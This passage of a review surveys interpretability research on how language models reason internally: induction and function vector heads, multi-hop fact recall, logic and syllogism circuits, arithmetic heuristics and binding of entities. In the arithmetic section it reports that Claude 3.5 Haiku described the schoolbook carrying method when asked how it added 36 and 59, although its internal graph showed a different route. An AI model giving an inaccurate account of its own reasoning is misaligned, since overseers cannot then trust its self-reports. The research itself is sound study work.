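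Llama did not always use the same heads for different relations and tasks. For symbolic induction heads, scores on ABA and ABB correlated at 0.54, but scores on synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so heads that promoted one relation tended to do little for the other or to work against it. Between different tasks, these heads' scores correlated at 0.34 to 0.42. Retrieval heads' scores on verbal analogies were almost unrelated to their scores on the other two tasks. We would expect a single general mechanism to use much the same heads for all these relations, so Llama seems instead to have several mechanisms of similar design that share some parts.

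### What a low correlation with induction heads shows

Yang and colleagues compared symbolic induction heads with ordinary induction heads by calculating every head's prefix-matching score on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. The correlation between this score and the symbolic induction score was 0.13 in the first version of the study and 0.11 in the extended one. They conclude that separate sets of heads implement the two mechanisms.

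With a correlation this low, one score accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other. This is good evidence that the strongest literal heads are generally not the ones that predict roles, but it doesn't rule out some overlap. Most of the 5,120 heads presumably do little on either test, and a handful could score highly on both without raising the correlation much. Counting the heads that rank near the top on both scores, as Yin and Steinhardt did for function vector heads, would be more informative.

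The correlation also can't show whether one kind of head feeds the other, because two heads that do different jobs in the same circuit will often have unrelated scores. In the induction circuit, for example, the induction head depends on a previous-token head, but the previous-token head attends to the token before the current one, so there is no reason to expect it to score highly on prefix matching.

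If literal matching feeds the symbolic mechanism, it most likely does so at the first stage, where the model has to notice that the third word repeats an earlier one. However, the comparison with prefix matching covered only the symbolic induction heads. Even if it had included the first-stage heads, it might have missed a connection, because a symbol abstraction head attends to the earlier copy of a word, while the prefix-matching score rewards attention to the token after that copy. So the mechanism relies on pattern matching in the broad sense of finding an earlier copy, but it isn't known to rely on induction heads.

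A more direct test would remove the literal induction heads and measure how well the model still solves ABA problems. Yang and colleagues removed only the heads that their own tests had picked out.

### Function vectors

Symbolic induction heads have much more in common with function vector heads. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, prompts with examples of antonyms and averaged its internal state at the last token. When they added this average to the model's state for a new word given without examples, the model produced the word's antonym 24.3 per cent of the time.

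They then looked for the heads responsible, using the test with shuffled answers that Yin and Steinhardt later adopted. They took the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads, called this set H, and added up the heads' average outputs for a task t:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in H} \bar a_t$$

The sum is the function vector for that task. Over six tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, adding it raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and that of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures count only questions that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After *The word "x" means*, GPT-J gave the antonym of x in 1.5 per cent of cases without the antonym vector and in 55.2 per cent with it.

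A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues built a vector that matched the antonym vector only in its top 100 output words, accuracy fell from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent. Adding a function vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that later layers still have to carry out the task. Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference to a function in a computer program, which identifies the function without running it.

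Function vectors can also be combined to some extent, like functions in a program. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the vector for naming the capital of the first country, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country, and it did so in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent when the model had ten examples of the task. The same method worked in only 7 per cent of cases for naming the antonym of the last word, so the vectors don't combine reliably.

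Todd and colleagues found that the top heads partly resemble induction heads. They attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head attends to the token it will copy, but not all of them show this pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

In the first version of their study, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between symbolic induction scores and function vector scores, and the extended version gives 0.86. They conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. The correlation is partly expected, because both scores measure how much the answer changes when an experimenter replaces a head's output at the last position, and here both used ABA and ABB problems. It shows that the heads that carry the role can also restore the rule when the examples have been scrambled, but not that the same heads carry the function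 vector for a task such as naming capitals.

The correlation also doesn't show that function vectors are symbolic in general, since they don't record which item fills which role. Yang and colleagues take it to mean that function vectors can implement symbolic computation, but one could equally conclude that symbolic induction heads are ordinary task heads whose task here is to repeat the first word.

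When Yang and colleagues instead calculated function vector scores at the third word of each example, the scores correlated at 0.47 with symbol abstraction scores and at only 0.06 with symbolic induction scores. The researchers suggest that the model identifies the rule separately in each example, and that the symbolic induction heads mainly combine the results. They also note Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function vector heads often develop out of induction heads. This could link the literal and symbolic heads through training, but it combines results from different models and tasks. Results from the models trained with less copying also suggest that function vector heads can develop without many induction heads.

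### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Ablation experiments on literal and more abstract copying provide better evidence than correlations. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* compares heads that copy one token at a time with heads that copy a whole word or concept. Many words consist of several tokens; *waxwing*, for example, may be split into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. If a head copies the whole word, its output just before *w* should also help the model predict *ax*, one step later. The researchers patched each head at this position and measured how much the probability of *ax* rose. For token copying, they measured the probability of the next token in a random sequence.

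In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Token heads attended to the next token, as induction heads do, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to store its meaning. The division wasn't perfect, since one head in Llama-2-7b had the third-highest score for token copying but also attended to the ends of words.

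The researchers then removed each kind of head and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or translate:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | unaffected | fails |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | gets worse | mostly survives |

This is a *double dissociation*, in which each kind of damage spares the ability that the other destroys. It is much harder to explain by general damage to the model than a single loss would be. The model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because it can do so by token or by meaning. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy word for word. Llama-3-8b, damaged in the same way, rewrote a loop in computer code as an equivalent one-line expression. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b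 and weaker for single-token words.

The study also separates concept heads from function vector heads. When the researchers patched concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word for *child* into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, the model produced *child* in Chinese. When they patched function vector heads between translation prompts, the output changed language but kept its meaning. So concept heads mainly carry the content, and function vector heads carry the operation to apply to it. The two sets overlap, since the top concept head was also the top function vector head in both Llama models.

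These results show that a trained model can copy meanings without the heads it needs for copying random tokens. This is good evidence that abstract copying doesn't depend on literal induction heads when the model runs. Both kinds of copying could still depend on shared components in earlier layers, and the two sets of heads could read from the same subspace. The result also doesn't apply directly to ABA problems, because a concept like *waxwing* keeps its meaning wherever it appears, while the variable A stands for *lamp* in one example and *moss* in another.

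### Leftover words in the role signal

The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still carry some information about which word filled the role, as shown by their correlation of 0.24 with the pattern for words. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain *content effects*, where a model reasons better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same. They say the model implements an approximate version of the three stages.

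The extended version tests how serious this is by training a linear classifier to tell from the heads' outputs whether a prompt followed ABA or ABB, then testing it on prompts with entirely different words. The classifier was right more than 98 per cent of the time for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, so the outputs contain a subspace in which the role is represented the same way whatever the word. This doesn't establish whether later heads read only from that subspace. The leftover information about the word is harmless if they do, but it could affect the answer if they also read the rest of the output. Swapping just the directions that carry the role, as Wu and colleagues did with digits and variable names in their small model, would help to settle this.

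Some evidence links weaker role signals to errors. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads in Llama-3.1 70B fitted the pattern for roles less well on problems the model got wrong (a correlation of 0.49) than on problems it got right (0.63). The difference was smaller for symbol abstraction heads (0.47 and 0.52). The problems used random tokens, so these results can't show that familiar or misleading content weakens the signals.

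The tasks require little of the model, which also limits what they show about reasoning in general. The model applies one rule once and gives the result as its answer. The three stages pass results to one another, but the model never has to use a conclusion as the premise of another inference, as it would to find Ann's boss's boss.

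## Multi-step inference traced inside pretrained models

Small models trained only to answer questions like "Who is Ann's boss's boss?" can learn to do so in a single pass through their layers, without first writing down who Ann's boss is. A pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of text, so it may have ways to reach the same answer without working out who Ann's boss is at all.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

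*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised it from a similar sentence in its training data.

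Single neurons are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million *features*, which are artificial neurons, only a few of which are active at once. Many features each respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a single prompt, an *attribution graph* shows which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

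In the graph for this prompt, *Dallas* features activate *Texas* features. The word *capital* activates features that promote the names of capitals, which the researchers label "say a capital". Both sets activate features that promote *Austin*. If the graph is right, inhibiting one branch should have little effect on the other, and the researchers found this in both directions. When they inhibited the *Dallas* features, the *Texas* features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the *capital* features, "say a capital" weakened and *Texas* hardly changed. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

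The most informative test replaces the intermediate result. The researchers ran the same prompt with *Oakland* instead of *Dallas* and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the *Texas* features and activated the *California* ones, and the model answered *Sacramento*. Nothing in the Dallas prompt suggests Sacramento, so the model must have used the state to find the capital. We would expect this result from composition, just as replacing Ben with Dan should produce Dan's boss.

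However, the second step depends partly on the kind of place involved. When the researchers inserted features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer, which should not be necessary if the step applied a general rule for finding the capital of any place.

The graph also contains a shortcut to *Austin* alongside the two steps. The swap can't show how much each route contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate *California*, and a strong enough activation can override a shortcut.

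We can learn little about induction heads from this case. *Dallas* occurs only once in the prompt, so the model has no earlier copy to match and must recall both facts from its weights. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given. It can show that information about Texas reached the end of the prompt, but it can't explain why a head attended to a particular position, the step in which any matching would take place.

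Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The Dallas case therefore shows that a pretrained model can reason in two steps internally, but not how often it does.

### Second hops that start too late

*Hopping Too Late* gives a better idea of how common such steps are. It covers six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters and 82,020 questions built from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The *bridge entity* here is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, the researchers dropped every question that a model could still answer without the equivalent of "Imagine" or "the performer of". This removed 10 to 14 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. The filter would miss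 an answer that the model had memorised for the whole question.

The researchers used a method called *Patchscopes* to read internal states. They inserted a state into a separate prompt in which the model describes a series of names, and checked which entity the model described. From the state at the end of "Imagine", they recovered the bridge entity for 46 to 75 per cent of the questions that the models answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared there around layer 9 on average, and the answer first appeared at the last position around layer 14, which fits a two-step process.

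These percentages may be too low, since the method can miss information that is present. But the researchers recovered the bridge entity nearly as often, for 41 to 78 per cent of questions, when a model knew both facts and still answered wrongly. Finding the bridge entity therefore doesn't show that the model used it. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier work repeatedly found that the model retrieves the bridge entity but its higher layers often fail to use it.

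*Hopping Too Late* attributes the failures to the second hop starting too deep in the network. By the time the model has identified John Lennon, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. The small models that had to store a fact twice, once for each hop, had the same difficulty. To test this, the researchers copied a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue, which gave it more layers to finish. This *back-patching* corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures.

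These figures probably overstate the support for the explanation. The researchers counted a repair if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some repairs may be luck. The evidence on timing is mixed. The bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers than in correct ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used the same decoding method and challenges the idea that bridge entities appear in earlier layers than the answer. For two-hop questions in GPT-J, the bridge entity appeared at the last position in layer 7.8 on average, slightly before the answer in layer 8.4. For three-hop questions, the answer appeared around layer 5 and the two bridge entities around layers 10 and 11, which looks more like direct association than step-by-step inference. However, the method doesn't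 recover every entity from every question, so the averages may come from partly different sets of questions.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) explains failures differently. It identifies attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model that link the two hops. Some of these heads work across languages, and others work in only one. Ablating them made the right answers to two-hop questions much less likely. Amplifying them produced correct answers in languages where the model had failed, without changing its weights. In those cases the model had the knowledge it needed, but the connection between the hops was too weak. This need not contradict *Hopping Too Late*, since a second pass through the same layers might also strengthen a weak connection.

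Models can answer some questions correctly without using a bridge entity. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that models frequently bypass the intermediate step and describes "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity directly to the last. Models can take shortcuts even when they succeed on new combinations of facts. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), small models learned to answer a kind of two-hop question missing from their training data once that data included examples mapping each bridge entity to itself, but they used a one-layer shortcut that only imitates composition.

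### Finding the right rule in the prompt

*A Implies B* (2024) uses logic problems whose rules and facts are given in the prompt and concern arbitrary letters, so a model cannot rely on stored associations. The rules might be "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts might be that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the model might be asked for the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the model should write a short proof that begins "A is true". To write even the first letter, it must find the rule about C, then the facts relevant to that rule, and then the fact that determines the answer.

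The researchers studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B just before they wrote this letter. Changing the question from C to E changes the right first letter from A to D, so any head whose output depends on the question should push the answer towards D when patched in. In Gemma-2-9B, this identified 13 heads that fall into four groups:

| Heads | Layers | Where they write | What they mainly attend to |
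|---|---|---|---|
| Four that locate the rule | 19–23 | C in the question | C in "A or B implies C" |
| Three that move this information | 20–24 | the final colon | C in the question |
| Four that process facts | 24–26 | the final colon | "A is true" |
| Two that decide | 28 and 30 | the final colon | the letter A in that fact |

In the typical locating head, the expected target received over 85 per cent of the attention to the problem. The share was about 50 per cent in the typical moving head, 60 per cent in the fact head and 80 per cent in the deciding head. The feed-forward layers mattered little, apart from the first one.

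The researchers then let only these 13 heads respond to the question about C and froze all others as if the question were about E. The gap between the logits of the two possible answers was 94 per cent of its normal size. On this scale, −100 per cent means that the model behaves as if asked about E. When the researchers also froze one of the four groups at a time, the figure fell to −97 per cent for the locating heads, −40 for the moving heads, 17 for the fact heads and −111 for the deciding heads, so the answer depends on all four. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so the test covers only what happens from there on and can't show how the model stored the rules and facts.

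The process starts with a literal match between the C in the question and the C in a rule. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rules and patched only the keys in that part of the prompt, the locating heads had the strongest effects, which confirms that they search for the rule instead of attending to a fixed position. The locating heads attend to the earlier copy itself, like the deduction heads in the small tree model, so they aren't induction heads. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each reuse their locating and deciding heads when they write a later part of the proof, as a general procedure would.

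It is less clear that Gemma-2-9B applies the rule it finds. The researchers tested the two smaller models only on "or", and in the example a model only needs to look for a true fact about a letter in the right rule. Gemma-2-27B also had to handle "and", where the same facts require a different first letter. Because B is false, the proof for "A and B implies C" must begin with B. This model has additional heads that attend to "and" and "or", and patching them from a prompt with the other word strongly shifted the answer. That is better evidence that a model applies the rule, although the analysis of Gemma-2-27B is only partial.

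The larger model is also less strictly sequential, since some of its fact heads affect the output without going through the deciding heads. The researchers expected the steps to be much more mixed, because three-layer models they trained on the task combine the steps and can already contain part of the answer in their second layer.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the division into phases and specialised heads in Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models, across several kinds of rules and numbers of hops. But it finds that feed-forward layers are causally important at some stages, which suggests that Gemma-2-9B's reliance on attention isn't general. The function of these layers is still unknown. The analysis covers only the problems the models solved, about 75 per cent for Qwen3 and 35 to 40 per cent for the other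 two families. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) studies written reasoning and likewise finds that heads that match a rule's conditions come before heads that choose a premise and a rule.

### Syllogisms and a misleading repetition

In a syllogism, literal matching can give the wrong answer. After "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", an induction mechanism that matches the phrase "A are" will predict B, because B followed it before, but the right answer is C. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) traces how GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 345 million parameters, avoids this mistake.

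Some heads copy B, and the rest of the circuit counteracts them. At the second B, four induction heads in layers 5 to 7 match it with the first B. At the position of C, a head in layer 11 uses this match to attend to the repeated B and write its negative, which lowers B's logit. Later heads carry the result, along with C, to the end of the prompt, where C's logit exceeds B's.

Kim and colleagues found the suppressing head by replacing the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then restoring one head's original output at a time. They traced its inputs with *path patching*, which changes only the connection between two components. So in this model, literal induction heads causally contribute to an inference that works for arbitrary letters. The induction heads detect a repetition, and a different head suppresses what they found.

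Together, these parts may compute something simpler than a rule of logic. Suppressing the repeated term and naming the remaining one gives the right conclusion here. But it should give the same answer after "All A are B. Some B are C", from which nothing about all A follows. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their results can't show whether the circuit distinguishes this invalid form from the valid one. They conclude that the circuit corrects errors and doesn't apply abstract logical principles as an expert would.

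When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit's heads restored the full gap between C and B for arguments written with letters. The result also held for numbers and for "Each … is" instead of "All … are". With words, the result depended on whether the premises were true. The circuit's heads recovered much of the gap for arguments such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal". For "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the model still needed these heads, but they were not enough.

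A further test suggests why. Replacing the subject, *men*, shouldn't affect whether *mortal* or *humans* comes next. When the terms were letters, this made no difference on average. When they were words, it reduced the logit gap by 0.66 on average, although the effect varied widely between prompts (±1.27). Kim and colleagues attribute this to other heads that carry world knowledge. The circuit itself may well process all content the same way, but its output competes with the output of these content-sensitive heads.

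The account covers a limited range of reasoning. GPT-2 Medium reached 60 per cent accuracy on only four of 15 valid forms of syllogism. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four, and for one more form on which the model's accuracy was 43 per cent. Two larger Pythia models and Llama 3.2 1B have a similar pattern, while Qwen2.5 models suppress B at the last position instead. But Pythia-1B answered only 30 per cent of the letter problems correctly, so having the pattern doesn't guarantee that suppression is strong enough to produce the right answer. No model in the study had more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

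### Arithmetic from partial answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining partial answers, even though arithmetic has exact rules that a symbolic mechanism could apply to any numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway that estimates the sum at around 92 and another that works out its last digit. The second pathway uses what amounts to a lookup table, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This gives a last digit of 5, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not appear in the attribution graph.

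Although the table is memorised, the model uses the same lookup in quite different tasks, as a rule-like procedure might reuse one of its steps. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active where an academic citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and the year comes next. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first, gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Sums can also serve as intermediate results. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as an answer, but other features detect that a multiplication follows and help the model reach 27.

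Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. For prompts such as "226 – 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. The researchers measured how well this circuit c accounts for the whole model M by its *faithfulness*:

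$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its average output. Llama3-8B's circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four basic operations. This doesn't mean it got 96 per cent of the answers right, because the correct answer's logit can be close to the highest without being the highest.

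The model's arithmetic depends mostly on about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons is active and classed 91 per cent of them as simple heuristics. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in this range. Others respond when the first number is even or when an operand lies in some range. Each heuristic fits many possible answers, but together they can favour a single one, such as 158. The 91 per cent figure depends on the researchers' own list of heuristic types and on how much a neuron's activity had to overlap with one of them to count.

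The ablations support the account without relying on that percentage. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by 29 points on average, from 95 per cent, on the problems that type should apply to, and had less effect on other problems. Removing the neurons that should matter for a particular problem hurt performance much more than removing the same number of unrelated ones. More heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower.

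In Pythia-6.9B, these heuristics formed gradually during training, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier or competing method. So no general mechanism replaced the heuristics, unlike in some of the small models. All four models represent each number up to some limit as a single token, and the researchers caution that a model that processes numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

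Some of the heuristics may come from a more unified method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) favours this reading, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the vectors for number tokens break down into waves of different periods. A wave with a period of ten has the same value at 6, 16 and 26, so a neuron that reads it would look like a heuristic for numbers that end in 6. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves, but regard them as only part of the mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* also finds that models can share this wave structure and still differ in how usable it is, so the waves alone aren't enough to identify the method.

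### How the routes combine

In several of these cases, different routes contribute to the same answer. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the logit of a token y is a sum over all components c, if we ignore the final normalisation:

$$\mathrm{logit}(y) \approx \sum_c u_y \cdot o_c$$

Here o is what a component has written at the last position, and u is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of y. Each component can raise or lower the logit of each token. Suppose the two-step route adds 3 to the logit of *Austin*, the shortcut adds 2, and the strongest competing token has a logit of 1. The model will answer *Austin* even if one of the routes fails completely.

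The evidence for such voting is best in arithmetic, where many small contributions add up, and in syllogisms, where some heads promote B while others suppress it. The evidence is weaker for stepwise and shortcut recall of facts. The Dallas graph shows both routes in one prompt, but *Hopping Too Late* removed the shortcuts it could detect before looking for the stepwise route. It acknowledges that other pathways most likely exist. In contrast, the groups of heads in Gemma-2-9B's logic circuit depend on one another in sequence, and the model has no second route when one group fails.

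The shares of behaviour that these studies explain are hard to compare. The 94 per cent for logic and the 0.96 for arithmetic each describe logits on one narrow type of problem. The 46 to 75 per cent for bridge entities is a share of questions, and the quarter reported by Lindsey and colleagues is a share of very varied prompts. None of these figures estimates how often a model reasons in steps in ordinary use. Several analyses also include only prompts that the model answered correctly, where competing routes are more likely to agree.

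Researchers could measure how much each of the two routes contributes by making them give different answers. In the Dallas prompt, they could gradually strengthen the *California* features and record when *Sacramento* overtakes *Austin*, then repeat the test with small towns that texts rarely mention alongside their state capital. If the shortcut contributes much to the answer, the answer should be harder to change for Dallas than for the small towns.

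## Shared representations that could link the mechanisms

Several mechanisms can promote the same token without using each other's results. For one mechanism to use another's result, an earlier component must write that result in directions of the residual stream that a later component reads. Pattern-matching heads and symbolic heads could share these directions even if no head belonged to both groups.

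### How two layers come to share a code

The induction circuit is the simplest case, since the induction head has to read what the previous-token head writes. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tracked how this link forms. They trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers, on 64-token strings. In each string, a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice, surrounded by other random tokens, and some tokens were much more common than others. They then tested the model on strings in which all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long.

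At first, the model learned only which tokens were common, and this didn't help with the new strings. Around step 2,000, its errors on both kinds of string dropped abruptly. A one-layer model learned only token frequencies, even after 20,000 steps.

To measure the link, the researchers took the ten directions in which the first head writes most strongly, V, and the ten directions in which the second head reads most strongly when it looks for a match, U. The *subspace matching score* is

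$$\mathrm{sim} = \sigma_{\max}(U^{\top} V)$$

where σ_max is the largest singular value of the product. It equals the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces, so it is 1 if they have a direction in common and 0 if they are completely perpendicular. The score jumped at the same time as the errors fell. The jump is more informative than the level, because this model's stream has only 64 dimensions, and two random ten-dimensional subspaces of it would already score about 0.7. A version of the score that averages over all ten directions gave similar results.

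A related measurement explains why the link works for any token. The product of the second head's matching matrix and the first head's writing matrix determines how strongly a current token x attends to a position with a record of token y. After the jump, this product was roughly a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, so the match was strong whenever x and y were the same.

The link also needed varied data, like the role representations in Li and Webb's models. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool, models with fewer than 740 segments failed to learn copying within 20,000 steps. With small pools, they memorised the segments instead. The threshold may well depend on the length of training, since models with 750 segments took longer to learn copying than models with 1,000.

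### The common bridge representation hypothesis

A large model has many previous-token heads and many induction heads. They could be linked in separate pairs, each with its own code, but Song and colleagues propose that they share one. According to their *common bridge representation hypothesis*, there is a low-dimensional subspace 𝒱 such that, ideally,

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathrm{span}(W_{OV,j}) = \mathrm{span}(W_{QK,k}^{\top})$$

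for every relevant earlier head j and later head k. W_OV is the matrix with which a head writes, and W_QK the matrix with which it matches. Any of the earlier heads could then supply any of the later ones. (The "bridge" here is the subspace, which is less than a causal link between pattern matching and a symbolic mechanism.)

They tested this in ten models, from GPT-2 to Gemma2-9B, first by shuffling matrices between heads. If all induction heads read the same subspace, swapping their matching matrices should do little harm. Swapping them lowered the probability of the correct token only slightly, while inserting matching matrices from random other heads lowered it a lot. The writing matrices of previous-token heads were also interchangeable.

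In the second test, they estimated the shared subspace from the induction heads' matching matrices, using only about 5 per cent of the stream's dimensions. They then edited the quarter of heads with the highest induction scores. The model's copying accuracy fell mildly when these heads could match only on the shared subspace, and heavily when they could match on everything except that subspace.

The second result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose the directions on which induction heads match most strongly. The first is more informative, since it shows that a small part of the stream contains nearly everything these heads need for matching. But the experiments show a common code only among heads that do literal matching, and nobody appears to have tested whether symbol abstraction heads or symbolic induction heads also use it.

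Some evidence points to a shared code for more abstract content. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* reports that the heads that infer an unstated "+1" from examples each write a different piece of that function. Later components must therefore be able to use the pieces together. The model reuses this mechanism for addition in base 8 and for multiple-choice questions whose answers are shifted by one letter.

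### Removing induction heads from symbolic tasks

If symbolic tasks depend on literal matching, models should perform worse on them when induction heads are removed. Song and colleagues built prompts that state the categories of several objects and then ask for the category of a new one, such as *lettuce*. In a symbolised version, they replaced the category names with arbitrary strings such as `!%`. They did the same with the names in sentences like the one about *John* and *Mary*.

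*Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?* (Zhong, 2025) gives results for six intact models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. All six scored perfectly on the normal prompts. They chose the right symbol 84 to 100 per cent of the time when symbols replaced names, and 45 to 90 per cent of the time when symbols replaced categories, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

Removing the 50 strongest induction heads barely affected accuracy on the normal prompts, but reduced it on the symbolised ones much more than removing 50 random heads did. Song and colleagues suggest that models can answer the normal prompts from memorised facts, but must combine those facts with copying to answer the symbolised ones. That would be an exchange, in which one part recalls that lettuce is a plant and another finds the symbol for plants. But the model could also match *lettuce* with the similar word *celery* and copy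 the symbol that followed it, without ever producing the result "plant". The ablation doesn't show which of the two happens.

The researchers also removed heads while models solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark in written steps. In a variant, symbols replaced names and objects, and the numbers were random. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Heads removed | Problems | Intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
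|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 50 | original | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| | | symbolised | 29 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama2-70B | 250 | original | 59 | 1 | 50 |
| | | symbolised | 87 | 10 | 76 |
| Llama3-70B | 250 | original | 89 | 51 | 87 |
| | | symbolised | 96 | 51 | 94 |

The losses are large, but Llama3-70B hardly got worse until the researchers had removed more than 100 heads. Either it has plenty of substitutes for its strongest induction heads, or some of the lower-ranked heads matter for another reason. Song and colleagues did not spare the top function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt did, removing induction heads did little special harm in their larger models, which makes the second explanation plausible.

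Despite an apparent conflict, these results are largely compatible with the evidence from Yang and colleagues and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that literal and abstract induction mostly use different heads. A string like `!%` has no useful meaning in these prompts, so a head that copies meanings can't supply it, and the model must copy it literally. A symbolised task can therefore need literal heads to produce its answer even if other heads work out which answer is right. The bridge hypothesis is also compatible with separate heads, because it concerns directions rather than heads.

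Removing induction heads also made Pythia models of every size worse at converting lower-case words to upper case, which is harder to reconcile because this task preserves meaning. Literal heads might matter more here because words in capitals often consist of several tokens, or the removed heads might have included some that copy meanings. Removing the shared subspace while a model solves ABA and ABB problems would test more directly whether the two mechanisms use the same representations.

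### Binding identifiers

To answer what Ben drinks after *Ann drinks tea. Ben drinks milk*, a model must have bound *milk* to *Ben*. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a model does this by adding a label, or *binding identifier*, to both members of a pair. For the second pair, the internal states would be

$$z_{Ben} = f(Ben) + b_2, \qquad z_{milk} = g(milk) + b'_2$$

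where f and g represent the content, and b₂ and b′₂ are the two halves of the label. To answer the question, the model looks for the drink whose label corresponds to Ben's. Feng and Steinhardt found this in the larger Pythia and Llama models. By adding the difference between two labels to the states, they could make a model treat an attribute as belonging to the other entity.

The label doesn't depend on the words it binds, as a symbolic mechanism requires. The model is still matching when it uses the label, but it matches labels instead of words. This resembles a bridge by abstraction, though it doesn't show that induction heads do the matching.

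In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that this is only part of how models retrieve bound entities. In short lists, models mostly retrieve an item by the position of its pair. In longer lists, position becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle, and models also rely on two other mechanisms. The *lexical* mechanism uses the other member of the pair as a search term, so that *Ben* leads to *milk*. The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

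The lexical mechanism is close to ordinary induction, since it finds an earlier *Ben* and retrieves what went with it. Literal matching and more abstract pointers can therefore contribute to the same answer. It is less clear whether they exchange any information, because each could find *milk* on its own and make it a more likely answer.

### Roles and fillers in one vector

Adding a role vector to a word's vector works as a label when each word has its own position in the text, but it fails when a single vector must hold several words and their roles. Suppose that (1, 2) represents *moss* and (3, 1) represents *drum*. Their sum is (4, 3), and adding vectors for roles A and B gives the same total whichever word has which role.

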